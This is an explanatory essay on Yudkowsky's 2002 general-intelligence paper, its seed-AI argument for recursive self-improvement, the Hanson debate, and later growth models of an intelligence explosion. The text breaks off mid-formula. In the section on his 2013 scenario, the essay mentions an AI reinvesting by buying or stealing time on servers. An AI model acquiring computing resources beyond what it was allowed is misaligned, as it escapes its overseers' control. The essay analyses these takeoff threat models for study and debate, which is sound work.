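# Yudkowsky's "Levels of Organization in General Intelligence" and its argument for a fast transition to superhuman AI

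## The 2002 paper and the mind it proposes to build

*Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002), by Eliezer Yudkowsky, is a long theoretical paper on how to build a machine with general intelligence, meaning the ability to learn and solve problems in many fields. Most of it describes a design for such a mind. In the last part, Yudkowsky argues that such a machine, once able to improve itself, would be unlikely to stay near the human level for long. He was then a Research Fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a donor-funded American non-profit he had helped found in 2000. The institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2013.

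The idea that machines might improve machines was decades old by 2002. The British statistician I. J. Good set it out in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better ones, a result Good called an "intelligence explosion". He also thought that designers would first need to understand more about the brain or about thought, and he offered a theory of how the brain stores memory and meaning. Yudkowsky's paper also joins a theory of the mind to a forecast, though it does not cite Good. His later paper, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, opens with Good's passage on the intelligence explosion.

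Yudkowsky posted the draft to two mailing lists on 7 April 2002, saying he would hold back further comment until he had some idea of readers' reactions. On 21 April he described it as a chapter for a forthcoming book called "Real AI". The book came out five years later as *Artificial General Intelligence* (Goertzel and Pennachin, 2007), with Yudkowsky's chapter (2007) on pages 389 to 501. The editors used the new title to name a field of research that aimed directly at general intelligence, when most AI work aimed at single tasks such as playing chess or diagnosing disease. They admitted that none of the approaches in the volume had "been terribly successful yet", and they placed Yudkowsky's at the "conceptual-design phase".

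Yudkowsky had no experiment or working program to present, and he wrote that he meant to start building as soon as his institute found the money. The paper has three parts. Part I covers what kind of thing intelligence is. Part II, by far the longest, sets out his theory of mind, which he calls deliberative general intelligence, or DGI. Part III is about "seed AI", his name for an AI designed to understand, modify and improve itself.

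Part I starts from evolutionary psychology, the study of the mind as a product of natural selection. A complex organ needs many genes at once. If five separate genes built the eye, and each occurred in only a fifth of the population, one person in 3,125 would have a complete eye. Selection therefore tends to make the genes for complex organs universal in a species, and people differ comparatively little. Yudkowsky concludes that AI researchers should study what separates a human from an amoeba and pay little attention to what separates a clever human from a dull one. He describes the mind as a large set of specialised parts that work only together, like the parts of a body, and holds that no single principle explains it.

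### The five levels

Yudkowsky introduces the parts by asking the reader to close their eyes and picture a triangular light bulb. He saw a glass pyramid with smoothed edges. Others might see a tetrahedron, or a fluorescent tube bent into a triangle. He estimates that the picture took him less than a second to form, and nearly all the mental work behind it was hidden from him. He says the exercise illustrates the theory but is not evidence for it.

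The bottom level of the design is **code**, the programs and data structures that programmers write directly. Its human counterpart is the neuron. Yudkowsky takes neurons to fire at most about 200 times a second, so a mental picture that forms in under a second can involve fewer than 200 sequential steps, however many neurons work in parallel. A computer of 2002 could run two billion steps a second, but only a few at once. A programmer therefore cannot simply copy the brain. Where a brain might compare a new sight with every stored memory simultaneously, a program might need a method that takes less computation, such as filing memories so that similar ones land in the same place. Code is also brittle. A random change to a program usually crashes it, while a similar disturbance in a neural circuit makes the circuit slightly less accurate.

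Ben Houston (2002), a student of cognitive science and neuroscience who answered the draft within a day, disputed some of this. He wrote that he had studied neurons that fire up to about 1,000 times a second, and that the changing chemistry inside each cell probably carries as much information as the firing does. His points bear on how hard it would be to match the brain in hardware, but they don't refute the scheme of levels.

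The level above code consists of the **sensory modalities**, systems like sight and hearing that use the processing beneath them to turn raw signals into edges, surfaces and objects. In humans these are largely innate, and Yudkowsky thinks programmers could write their artificial equivalents by hand. Their main job is to keep a thing looking the same while the signal changes, as in his example of colour vision. Natural surfaces differ in about five to seven independent ways in how they reflect light, yet the human eye has only three kinds of colour receptor. Measurements of daylight under 622 conditions show that natural lighting varies in just three ways, so three kinds of receptor are enough to make a surface look the same colour at noon and at sunset.

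An AI would not need human senses. Yudkowsky suggests beginning with a sense for simulated billiard balls, for a Go board of 100 by 100 points, or, hardest of the three, for computer code. DGI requires the feature detectors of any such sense to run in reverse as well, so that the mind can form images, such as that of the light bulb, from the top down. He concedes that reversible detectors were consistent with the neuroscience of the day but not established by it. His best hint that they exist is that, in the cat, about ten times as many nerve fibres run from the visual cortex back to the relay station that feeds it as run forward.

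**Concepts** are patterns that the mind abstracts from sensory experience and keeps. The mind uses a concept such as "red" both to recognise red things and to turn an imagined thing red, which is much harder. To picture a red lemon, it must change the colour but keep the curve, the shading and the texture of the skin. Painting every point the same red would produce a flat patch with a lemon's outline. Imagining a triangular light bulb requires the same selectiveness, because "triangular" should contribute only a shape, and not the colour of some remembered triangle. A flat triangle conflicts with a solid bulb, so a related concept, the pyramid, fits better. The concept "light bulb" also includes the fact that bulbs are made of glass, and a glass pyramid would have sharp edges, so the mind makes them smooth. Yudkowsky says he can only guess how the mind finds and resolves these conflicts.

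**Thoughts** are arrangements of concepts made for a single occasion, typically in the form of a sentence. "Triangular light bulb" is a small piece of one. It has a structure because "triangular" modifies "light bulb", and applying "light-bulb-like" to "triangle" would give a different picture. Yudkowsky summarizes the middle levels of his scheme as "Modalities are wired; concepts are learned; thoughts are invented."

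The top level is **deliberation**, in which sequences of thoughts explain, predict, plan and design. Picturing the light bulb doesn't require deliberation, because the image forms by itself, but working out how to manufacture it would. Yudkowsky's example is the design of a bicycle. The designer works down from "good transport" to fast propulsion, then to pushing on the ground, then to a wheel, and finally to spokes and tyres that they can specify outright. He regards this backward reasoning, from a wanted result to an action nobody had listed beforehand, as the hardest test of a mind's model of the world, harder than predicting events or choosing the best of a few given options.

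### Arithmetic without addition

Yudkowsky says the levels matter because earlier AI researchers had skipped most of them. He calls this the most debilitating mistake in the field and illustrates it with an imaginary research team that wants a computer to do sums but does not know how addition works.

A real processor adds two numbers by treating each as a row of 32 binary digits and applying a few simple rules to the digits. The imaginary team sees only whole numbers, so it builds an "expert system", a program made of facts that human experts have typed in, with one entry for every sum, such as 2 + 2 = 4 or 21 + 16 = 37. Each 32-bit number has about four billion possible values, so the complete table needs about eighteen billion billion entries. In Yudkowsky's parody, volunteers on the internet type in sums, philosophers debate how the symbol "thirty-seven" gets its meaning, and futurists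 insist that Artificial Addition has failed only for lack of computing power.

Yudkowsky's real target was the semantic network, a popular way of storing knowledge as labelled points joined by labelled links. Such a network might record that a hamburger is a food. He argues that if every label were replaced with a random code, nobody could work out whether "G0025" had meant a hamburger or a chair, because the links carry too little of what a person knows from seeing, holding and eating a hamburger. He grants that the arithmetic comparison is partly unfair and proves nothing about real AI projects. An addition table at least contains regularities that an outsider could spot, which gives it an advantage over a semantic network.

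The best-known project of the kind he had in mind was Cyc, which Douglas Lenat began in the mid-1980s. According to Goertzel and Pennachin, a large group of trained staff typed common-sense knowledge into a database as logical statements. The two thought the database might one day be useful to a general AI but covered only a small part of what an intelligent mind needs.

Yudkowsky instead proposes that the machine learn its concepts, and he uses the number five as an example. Suppose the AI remembers one group of five objects. To test a new group, it pairs each object with one from the remembered group and checks that nothing is left over on either side. A programmer could write a faster counter in minutes, but the AI can change the steps of the learned version to make new tests. It can test for "more than five" by requiring something to be left over in the new group, or for "the same number"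 by comparing two new groups with each other. It can't modify a built-in counter this way, and such a counter works only on the kinds of object its programmer thought of.

The AI would acquire such concepts through graded puzzles in a simulated world. In one format, it must choose correctly at ten gates in succession. With two options at each gate, random guessing would succeed about once in 1,024 attempts. Even so, the AI might learn the wrong concept. If it takes a steady amount of time to process each object, it could pass every gate using the concept "things-it-takes-about-20-milliseconds-to-understand" without ever forming the idea of five. Any method of teaching by results has this problem, which Yudkowsky identified without observing it in a working system.

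### Physics envy and the crude but complete mind

Yudkowsky blames "physics envy" for how much researchers had left out. By this he means the hope that one simple principle underlies intelligence, as a few equations underlie physics. "Simplicity is the grail of physics, not AI," he writes. In his account, AI researchers had spent most of fifty years acting on such hopes. Each school took one feature of the mind, such as logic or parallel processing, to be the essential one. When the results disappointed, researchers abandoned the school's tools along with its theory. He cites EURISKO, a program by Lenat that could modify its own rules of thumb. Its methods had intrigued people, but almost nobody reused them.

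Not everyone in the 2007 volume agreed. Marcus Hutter's chapter defines an ideal intelligent agent mathematically, and in their preface Goertzel and Pennachin praise his and Jürgen Schmidhuber's work as a reasonable abstract account of general intelligence. They add that it is not in itself a practical approach to engineering, and Yudkowsky's complaint was about engineering. He remarks that knowing a bicycle consists of atoms does not tell anyone where to put them.

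Yudkowsky proposes building all the necessary parts at once, each in a primitive form. Evolution could not do this because it has no foresight. It produced elaborate animal minds first and added general intelligence last. A human designer can plan ahead and begin with a "complete but imbecilic mind". However stupid this first mind is, its intelligence helps build the rest. At first it would improve only small parts of itself, using clear measures of success that the programmers supply. Even this might be useful, since people find such work boring and a computer can do it quickly.

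### How capable AI was in fact built

The leading AI systems of 2026 were built differently. Their developers train a large neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, to predict what comes next in an enormous quantity of text. The training procedure adjusts the numbers a little after each batch of errors. Further training rewards answers that people prefer and solutions that pass a check, and many systems also learn from images and sound. The developers rely on one general method and a great deal of data and computing power, rather than writing a visual system by hand or planning a sequence of lessons leading up to the number five.

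This counts heavily against the paper as a guide to engineering. Yudkowsky listed neural networks among the stand-alone tools that could not substitute for a complete design. He allowed that they could learn any problem with a sufficiently smooth path to the solution, "relative to available computing power". He treated this dependence on computing power as a limit, but the available power grew enormously over the next two decades, and the limit rose with it. The futurists in his parable blamed everything on slow computers, which was wrong for addition tables but would have been largely right for neural networks.

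He also had the order of events wrong. He expected that real conversation between people and AIs "might come much later in development", perhaps as an ordinary skill that a working mind would pick up. Instead, language came first, and AI systems gained much of their general ability through it. The argument about G0025 also looks weaker now. A language model receives words and fragments of words as arbitrary code numbers, which is very nearly the renaming that Yudkowsky thought would destroy all meaning. Yet it recovers a great deal of meaning from the way those codes occur together in trillions of words of text. He may have been right about the hand-made semantic networks he was attacking, which contain far less evidence, but he was wrong to think that sensory experience was the only remedy.

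Still, a good part of the paper holds up in the comparison. Yudkowsky thought the second-worst error in AI, after skipping levels, was to hand-code what a machine should learn. He wanted concepts to come from a large, messy store of experience. Trained networks get theirs that way, while the hand-typed databases he criticised did not lead to general AI. His guess about the order of development was also partly right. Early language models did many things badly and improved broadly, which is closer to the crude but complete mind he envisioned than to a chess program that slowly acquires other skills.

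The attack on physics envy can be defended too, if one separates the training method from what it produces. The method is simple, but the trained network may be as intricate as Yudkowsky thought a mind must be. Evolution is the obvious precedent, since it is a blind and simple process that produced the human brain, as he stresses. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how one of the company's Claude models adds two-digit numbers. They found that one pathway estimates the rough size of the answer, another works out the last digit, and the two combine at the end. No programmer designed either pathway, so the model had acquired a lower level for addition, of a sort, from examples alone.

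Yudkowsky had allowed for something like this in his first endnote. A commercial AI project with many kinds of customer, he wrote, might begin with a shallow design that loosely joins abilities in separate fields. Its researchers might later notice that their work kept producing specialised internal parts, which hinted at a deeper and more integrated architecture. This only loosely resembles today's systems, because he imagined the parts emerging from a research programme, not a training run. Pathways for arithmetic also do not amount to his five levels, and many rival theories of mind would predict some kind of specialised structure too. The endnote does show that he did not think deliberate design was the only route to such an architecture.

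Yudkowsky gave up on the design quite soon. He lists the paper among the older essays on his website, in an entry he wrote while the book was still due in late 2006. He says there that he no longer considers the theory useful for building an AI from scratch, though he still rates it "a decent hypothesis" about how human general intelligence evolved. Elsewhere on the page he calls everything he produced in 2002 or earlier "completely obsolete". He kept his expectation of what the first such AI would do, however, and on the same page he credits Good with the intelligence explosion and presents it as a live possibility.

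## How self-improvement is meant to feed on itself

That expectation comes from Part III of the paper, which takes for granted that somebody has built a mind of the kind described in Part II and asks what happens next. Yudkowsky doesn't number his steps, but the argument runs roughly like this:

1. Evolution designed the human mind without foresight, so it left many possible improvements untried.
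2. Programmers could build a seed AI, which uses whatever intelligence it already has to help design the rest of itself.
3. Each part that the AI improves becomes partly its own work. When the AI gets smarter, it can return to that part and improve it again.
4. One gain can therefore set off others. Human culture also builds on itself, but the brains behind it stay the same, whereas an AI's gains would improve the thing that makes them.
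5. Beyond some point, the gains at each level are enough to carry the AI to the next level without human programmers.
6. Human intelligence is no natural stopping place, so an AI that keeps improving is unlikely to stay near it for long.

The argument depends mostly on the claim that the gains from self-improvement eventually become large enough to keep the process going. Yudkowsky gives reasons to think this is possible, but no measurements showing that it would happen.

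### A designer without foresight

Evolution keeps random mutations that help an animal survive and breed at the time, so it can't make two changes that help only in combination. Yudkowsky's example is the genetic code, in which DNA has 64 three-letter "words" but uses them to specify only 20 amino acids and a stop signal. Assigning a new amino acid to one of the spare words would widen the range of possible proteins, but it would also corrupt existing proteins all over the body unless millions of other changes happened at the same time. Human programmers routinely make coordinated changes.

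Deliberate thought also came too late for evolution to rebuild the older parts of the brain around it, since Yudkowsky puts the age of modern humans at only 50,000 to 100,000 years. He concludes that the human design has flaws an intelligent designer could avoid. That seems right, but it doesn't show how hard better designs are to find. Yudkowsky grants that evolution probably put more total effort into the simpler levels of the mind than a programming team could.

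A seed AI would have some advantages over its human designers. With a built-in sense for code, it could perceive the structure of a program directly. Yudkowsky compares a human programmer to a painter with no visual cortex who has to work pixel by pixel. The AI could also add hardware. Over five million years of evolution, the front part of the human brain grew about sixfold relative to that of other primates. Computing power that doubles every eighteen months grows sixfold in 3.9 years. Yudkowsky admits that intelligence depends more on software than on hardware, so the comparison shows how fast an AI's resources could grow but not how much smarter they would make it.

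### Gains that improve the improver

Yudkowsky divides any self-improving process into an improver and a pool of content it works on. Human brains, for instance, work on a pool of knowledge. New knowledge makes further knowledge easier to acquire, so culture has grown faster and faster, but the brains have hardly changed. He calls this a **weakly self-improving process**. The evolution of early humans is another, because each adaptation made others possible while natural selection itself did not improve.

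In a **strongly self-improving process**, changes to the pool also raise the intelligence of the improver. A seed AI would be the first known case. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) credits Yudkowsky with this idea of recursive self-improvement, and distinguishes gains in a system's capacity to improve from gains in its performance at a task. For example, a program that gets better at chess has not necessarily become better at improving itself.

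Suppose a seed AI rewrites the memory-search routine its programmers wrote. The new routine is partly a product of the AI's own intelligence, so if anything later makes the AI smarter, whether its own work or the programmers', it may find a better way to write the routine again. Yudkowsky calls this **self-encapsulation**, and it spreads as the AI reworks more of its parts. He cautions that a second round of improvement does not guarantee a third, and that while the AI has reworked only a few small components, the effect will be minor compared with what the programmers do.

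Yudkowsky argues in an endnote that an AI can raise its general intelligence by improving the simpler processes underneath it, such as memory search. He is answering the objection that a mind improving itself is circular, which he rejects because the AI never has to improve "intelligence" as a whole.

### Where the list of stages stops

The paper lists several series of stages, which Yudkowsky calls epochs, and one series tracks who does the work. At first, the AI can do no more than an optimizing compiler, a standard tool that makes programs run faster without changing their design. Next, it understands and improves a handful of its own components, though this hardly speeds up the project. Later, it does a significant share of the work, but nearly all the overall progress still depends on the programmers' creativity. By the last stage, the AI and the programmers make the same kinds of improvement,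 and the programmers are only better at it or have more time.

A parallel list describes whether the AI's improvements lead to further improvements. At first the AI has fixed routines, and it stops improving once it has applied them everywhere. It then learns to search for improvements, but steady gains require exponentially more computing power. In the third stage it seldom runs out of things to try, but only the programmers can make it smart enough to see new kinds of improvement. In the last stage, the AI sometimes makes itself smart enough to see them.

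Yudkowsky deliberately ends both lists there. He writes that the next question is taboo in AI research, where people had grown wary of discussing human-level machines after earlier predictions failed. He then names the stages he left out: one where the AI contributes as much as its programmers, one where it contributes more, and **open-ended self-improvement**. In this last stage, by the time the AI has used up the improvements it can see, they have made it smart enough to see a new set. This happens every time, rather than sometimes, so progress can continue without programmers.

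An AI might reach this point before it matched humans overall, because its sense for code could make it better than them at programming first. Yudkowsky even allows that a system with no general intelligence might reach it, because evolution managed without any.

### Ladders, dominoes and arithmetic

Yudkowsky explains open-ended improvement with two images. The first is a ladder, where progress depends on whether the view from one rung reveals enough opportunities to reach the next. The second is a row of dominoes, where one falling piece may knock over a few others or the whole row. He uses these images to argue that people will misjudge self-improvement if they look at the size of a single gain, because the result depends on everything that gain sets off.

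The paper has no formula for this, but a simple illustration, which is not Yudkowsky's, makes the domino image exact. Suppose each gain triggers, on average, *k* further gains of the same size. One gain leads to *k* more, those lead to *k*², and so on. As long as *k* is below 1, the total is

1 + *k* + *k*² + *k*³ + … = 1/(1 − *k*)

| Further gains triggered by each gain (*k*) | Total, counting the first gain |
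|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 100 |
| 1 or more | no limit |

A small increase in *k* matters much more when *k* is close to 1. Going from 0.5 to 0.55 raises the total from 2 to about 2.2, but going from 0.95 to 1 removes the limit on the total. At exactly 1, each round adds as much as the last, and above 1, each round adds more. The speed also depends on how long a round takes. At *k* = 1.1, the gain per round doubles in a little over seven rounds, which is about a week if a round takes a day and about seven years if it takes a year.

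The illustration also holds *k* constant, but *k* might change in a real project. If the AI finds the easy improvements first, *k* could start above 1, then fall below it and halt the process. The ladder image fits this possibility better than the dominoes do, since one rung may be out of reach even after many easy ones.

### What Yudkowsky said about speed

Yudkowsky is cautious about predicting the speed of self-improvement. He expects human programmers to dominate the early stages. He notes that human culture has grown exponentially, but with an already powerful intelligence behind it, while a seed AI would begin with a feeble one. So we can't infer from culture that an AI's early growth would be at least exponential, or that its later growth would be at most exponential. He writes that "we have no idea" where the open-ended point lies or how fast progress would be beyond it. But he finds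 it hard to believe that any limit would keep a strongly self-improving process as slow as a weakly self-improving one.

Yudkowsky had been much more definite about timing ten months earlier. The glossary of *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) defines a **hard takeoff** as a passage from human-level intelligence or below to something far superior "over the course of days or hours". A table in the same work gives "weeks or hours to superintelligence". The table lists cautious assumptions for safety designers to plan around, so its figure alone doesn't show what Yudkowsky expected, but he also says that he thinks an extremely rapid takeoff is the most likely outcome. The 2002 paper neither repeats these figures nor argues for them, so refuting them would not refute the paper.

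In late 2008 Yudkowsky again gave a timescale, in a long exchange of blog posts with Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University. The posts make up most of *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom" was Yudkowsky's word for a sudden leap by one AI far beyond everything around it, taking "weeks or hours rather than years or decades".

Yudkowsky compared self-improvement to the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built under a Chicago sports stadium in 1942 by stacking layers of graphite and uranium. Splitting a uranium atom releases neutrons, which may split more atoms. Here *k* is the average number of further splits each split causes. Fermi calculated that *k* would reach 1 between the 56th and 57th layers. With the 57th layer in place and the control rods far enough out, *k* was 1.0006, and the neutron intensity doubled every two minutes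 until Fermi shut the reactor down. If *k* had been 0.9994, the reaction would have died away after a total of about 1,667 splits for each initial one, according to the formula above.

Some of the neutrons in Fermi's reactor emerged only after a delay, so the reaction doubled slowly. Yudkowsky points out that a reaction that doesn't depend on the delayed neutrons can double in a tenth of a second at the same *k*. The comparison therefore illustrates thresholds well, and it also shows that crossing one doesn't by itself determine how fast growth will be. He calls the analogy inexact. One uranium atom splits much like another, but a programmer can't apply the same improvement to the same line of code twice, so each gain has to be a new discovery.

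He nevertheless argued that self-improvement should either fizzle out or explode, because steady improvement would require diminishing returns of exactly the right strength. His example of fizzling out was Lenat's EURISKO, which made some useful changes to its own rules and then stalled. In 2001 he had called it, in a sense, the first attempt at a seed AI. So the closest thing to a real test ended with *k* below 1, although EURISKO had no general intelligence and is weak evidence about a program that does.

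### Hanson's objection

Hanson thought machine intelligence might bring a transition within the next century that would last several years and leave the world economy growing a hundred to a thousand times faster, but he doubted that one project would do this alone. According to a summary by Kaj Sotala in the same book, Hanson put the chance of a single hand-coded AI going suddenly from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful at under 1%, and Yudkowsky put it at over 10%.

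Hanson's favourite case was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that a team should use computers to build better tools, then use those tools to build even better ones. By 1968 his group could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Few teams have ever had such a head start, yet the group did not become radically productive, even at making tools. It lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson thought the group fell short because useful tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones come from a large community of builders and users.

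Hanson thought the same would hold for AI. If most progress comes from accumulating small pieces of knowledge and skill, and projects share them through common standards, the whole industry may grow quickly while no project gets far ahead. To get ahead, a lone project would need many powerful insights into how to design a mind. Twenty insights that each doubled its effectiveness would make it about a million times as effective, and Hanson considered even that nowhere near enough to outdo the rest of the world. He also found Yudkowsky's mathematics unpersuasive, because economies contain many loops in which one thing speeds up another, and these usually add up to steady exponential growth.

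Yudkowsky replied to the Engelbart example that better tools don't change the brain itself. In the terms of his paper, Engelbart had only weak self-improvement. On sharing, he replied that AIs with different designs would find it hard to trade what they had learned. If two of them each formed their own concept of an apple, their thoughts would in effect be in different languages. An AI could change its own code far more easily than it could sell the change to an AI built another way, so mostly it alone would benefit from its gains. This fairly described the field in 2008, when nobody bought ready-made knowledge to plug into a new AI.

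Yudkowsky's second reply matters more for the 2002 paper. He argued that even if AIs shared everything, people could not install the improvements in their own brains, so the AIs as a group would surpass humans. The paper's conclusion that AI would not stay near human level for long does not require one AI to outpace the others. Hanson's evidence about sharing is strong against the lone AI in a basement, but it doesn't show that AI as a whole would stay near human ability. His point about ordinary economic growth is a stronger argument for that.

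### AlphaGo and language models

Yudkowsky and Hanson both later claimed some support from events. In 2017 the AI company DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go entirely by playing against itself. Within three days it surpassed the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol the year before. Yudkowsky took this as evidence for his side, since a simple design had made centuries of human Go knowledge unnecessary and had not relied on content from other AI projects. Hanson replied that computer science already had many simple, general tools that outdo people at particular tasks, such as sorting lists, and that a few more of them did not bring general intelligence close. The result is better evidence about learning speed than about self-improvement, because AlphaGo Zero learned from its own improving play but could not redesign the learning procedure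 that DeepMind had given it.

Language models developed in ways that neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky had expected. In 2008 Hanson had called it "pure fantasy" to get human-level intelligence by feeding raw data into the right architecture, and Yudkowsky had rejected neural networks. Yudkowsky said in 2021 that models such as GPT-3 had simpler designs and more general abilities than he had argued for in his debate with Hanson, and that reality was therefore even further from Hanson's position than his own had been. In 2023, after ChatGPT's release, Hanson still thought that a sudden takeover by one self-improving AI required too many unlikely assumptions at once.

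The generality of these models favours Yudkowsky, who had doubted that separate specialised AIs could each reach human level in one field. The other evidence favours Hanson more. He had said that an AI would have to inherit much of what humans already know, and language models do that by learning from human writing. Developers now download trained models and build on them, which is the trade in ready-made knowledge that Yudkowsky thought so difficult. Several companies also have systems with similar abilities and designs.

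Recent writers have broadened the idea of self-improvement. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) counts an AI that builds an entirely new AI as well as one that edits its own files. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) includes gains from many AIs that divide the work among them. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), the feedback loop can include AI agents, human researchers, automated tests and computing hardware. Yudkowsky's feedback argument still applies, because the improver can be a company or an industry as well as a single program. But it is harder to tell whether the loop is closed because, as the same work points out, AI can take on more and more of the research without each round of improvement making the next one easier.

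## Is the feedback strong enough? Growth models and measurements

Whether one gain sets off enough others is a quantitative question. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) restated the row of dominoes as a problem about investment. He asked how much intelligence an AI gains when it uses its intelligence to find better algorithms or obtain more and faster computers, and whether that return holds up when it reinvests.

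Yudkowsky sketched three answers. In the "intelligence fizzle", each step in performance takes exponentially more computing power, and the easy discoveries go first. People might build an AI as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann and find that a million copies achieve little more than one. In the "intelligence combustion", which is roughly Hanson's view, AI behaves like the rest of the economy, and growth speeds up gradually as AI takes over more of the work. In the "intelligence explosion", the returns are high enough for a sudden leap. One argument for this case was that evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so better brains had not become drastically harder to find.

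Yudkowsky argued for an intelligence explosion, but he admitted that "we do not have a strong grasp" of how hard it should be to improve a general AI. He wanted each side of the debate to write down its return curve in a form that historical evidence could contradict, and he left the question open.

### The growth equation

Economists who have taken up the problem often start from one equation:

d*A*/d*t* = *cA*ᵖ

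Here *A* is the AI's capability, or its efficiency, meaning how much a given amount of computing power achieves. The left side is the speed at which *A* rises. The constant *c* sets the pace, and the exponent *p* determines how much the present level of *A* helps to raise it further. At *p* = 1, doubling *A* doubles the speed, which gives exponential growth. Below 1, doubling *A* less than doubles the speed, and above 1 it more than doubles it. If *c* is 1 and *A* starts at 1, the three cases run as follows:

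| Exponent | *t* = 0.5 | *t* = 0.9 | *t* = 0.99 | *t* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *p* = 0.5 | 1.6 | 2.1 | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| *p* = 1 | 1.6 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| *p* = 2 | 2 | 10 | 100 | infinite |

The cases differ in how long each doubling takes. At *p* = 1 every doubling takes 0.69 units of time. At *p* = 0.5 the first takes 0.83 and the second 1.17. At *p* = 2 the first takes 0.5, the second 0.25 and the third 0.125, so infinitely many doublings occur before *t* = 1. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord of Oxford University doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite. The infinity is a sign that something missing from the equation must become important before then.

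Discoveries lower *p* when they use up the easy ideas. In a standard model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995, a fixed research staff gives *p* = 1 − β, where β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Growth therefore slows unless the staff grows. But if AI does the research, more efficient algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers, and *p* becomes 1 − β + λ. λ is 1 if researchers working at the same time never duplicate each other's work, and lower the more they do. If λ is 0.7, growth accelerates when β is 0.5 (*p* = 1.2) but not when β is 0.9 (*p* = 0.8).

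The letter *r* has different meanings in different papers. Ord uses it for the exponent, called *p* here. Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses it for a ratio, such as the number of times efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. In the simple case above, this ratio is λ/β. With λ at 0.7 and β at 0.5, Ord's *r* is 1.2 and the ratio is 1.4. Both pass 1 at the same point, but their values are not otherwise comparable.

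Whether returns appear to diminish also depends on the scale chosen for *A*. Yudkowsky mentions that a chess program's Elo rating rises only steadily as its computing power grows exponentially, which looks like diminishing returns. Ord points out that Elo is the logarithm of a more basic measure of playing strength, and on that measure the gains are exponential too.

### How long a round takes

The equation treats feedback as continuous, but real AI systems improve in rounds, because somebody has to design, train and test each system before it can help build the next. Ord calls the length of a round the **generation time**, and he showed in August 2026 that whether growth can head toward infinity depends on it.

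Suppose each round adds *A*² to *A*, which is the nearest discrete equivalent to *p* = 2. Starting from 1, the sequence runs 1, 2, 6, 42, 1806, and the next number is over three million. This grows faster than any exponential. But if each round takes the same time, only finitely many rounds fit into any period, so *A* stays finite. The continuous version becomes infinite at *t* = 1, while the discrete version, with rounds one unit long, has only reached 2 by then.

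*A* can reach infinity in a finite time only if the rounds shrink towards zero quickly enough for their total length to be finite. If the first round takes two years, the second one year, the third six months and so on, infinitely many rounds fit into four years, and *A* becomes infinite even if each round adds only 1. Rounds of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on shrink too slowly, because their sum has no limit.

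Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. An AI might redesign the software around a model in seconds, but a better way of training the model takes months, and a successor to today's chip-making machines could take decades. The quick loops improve only a small part of the whole and would probably soon run out of improvements to make. He finds it plausible that growth would speed up as AI replaced human researchers, then settle into a much faster exponential and eventually level off.

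This is a much stronger objection to the mathematical infinity than to a fast takeoff. If a round took a month, the sequence above would pass 1,800 in four months. Ord notes that even a tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of progress into each year. Yudkowsky's 2001 figure of "days or hours" is harder to reach, since it would need rounds far shorter than a month or an enormous gain from a single round.

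Ord also concludes that measuring a limited stretch of the growth curve cannot prove or rule out an explosion without strong assumptions about the curve's shape, because high returns may later fall and low returns may later rise.

### Chips as well as ideas

In Yudkowsky's 2013 explosion scenario, an AI could reinvest quickly by rewriting its software or by buying or stealing time on existing servers, without waiting for anyone to build a chip factory. But AI research also uses computing power, because researchers often test an idea by training a model with it. A laboratory with only enough chips for a hundred large tests a year can't run more by adding AI researchers.

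Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how far extra thinking can make up for scarce chips. Economists express this as an elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is above 1, researchers can work around a shortage of chips, for instance by choosing experiments better or learning more from small ones. If σ is below 1, the supply of chips caps research effort. An intelligence explosion through software alone would then require ideas to get so much easier to find that a fixed human staff could have set one off. Whitfill and Wu find that fairly implausible.

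They gathered 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, and looked at how the mix of chips and staff changed as chips became cheaper relative to wages. When they treated raw computing power as the input to research, σ came out at 2.58, because computing power had become much cheaper and the companies used far more of it per employee. That estimate leaves room for an intelligence explosion. They then counted the experiments a company could run at close to the scale of its largest models. Those models had grown so fast that each experiment cost more than before, and σ came out at about zero. This nearly excludes an explosion, because it means that more thinking adds nothing without more experiments.

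The data are too poor to choose between them. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much for research as for training its main models, a ratio taken from a press report about OpenAI in 2024. But Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite a later estimate that 90% of OpenAI's development computing in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. An error in the assumed ratio would affect σ only if the true ratio changed over the decade. The higher result also fell from 2.58 to 0.89, just below the dividing line, when Whitfill and Wu priced computing power differently as a check.

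### The 15% threshold

Cunningham and colleagues, a group that includes Whitfill and Wu, found a way round this problem. If someone could measure how much a more capable model speeds up research in practice, the measurement would already include the effect of any shortage of chips. They ask whether AI progress has reached **self-sustaining acceleration**, meaning that it would keep speeding up with no growth in outside inputs such as researchers or computing power. Better algorithms produce a more capable model from the same chips, and the more capable model helps to find better algorithms. In their model, progress accelerates by itself if

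(return to research) × (research effort gained from capability) × (capability gained from better algorithms) > 1

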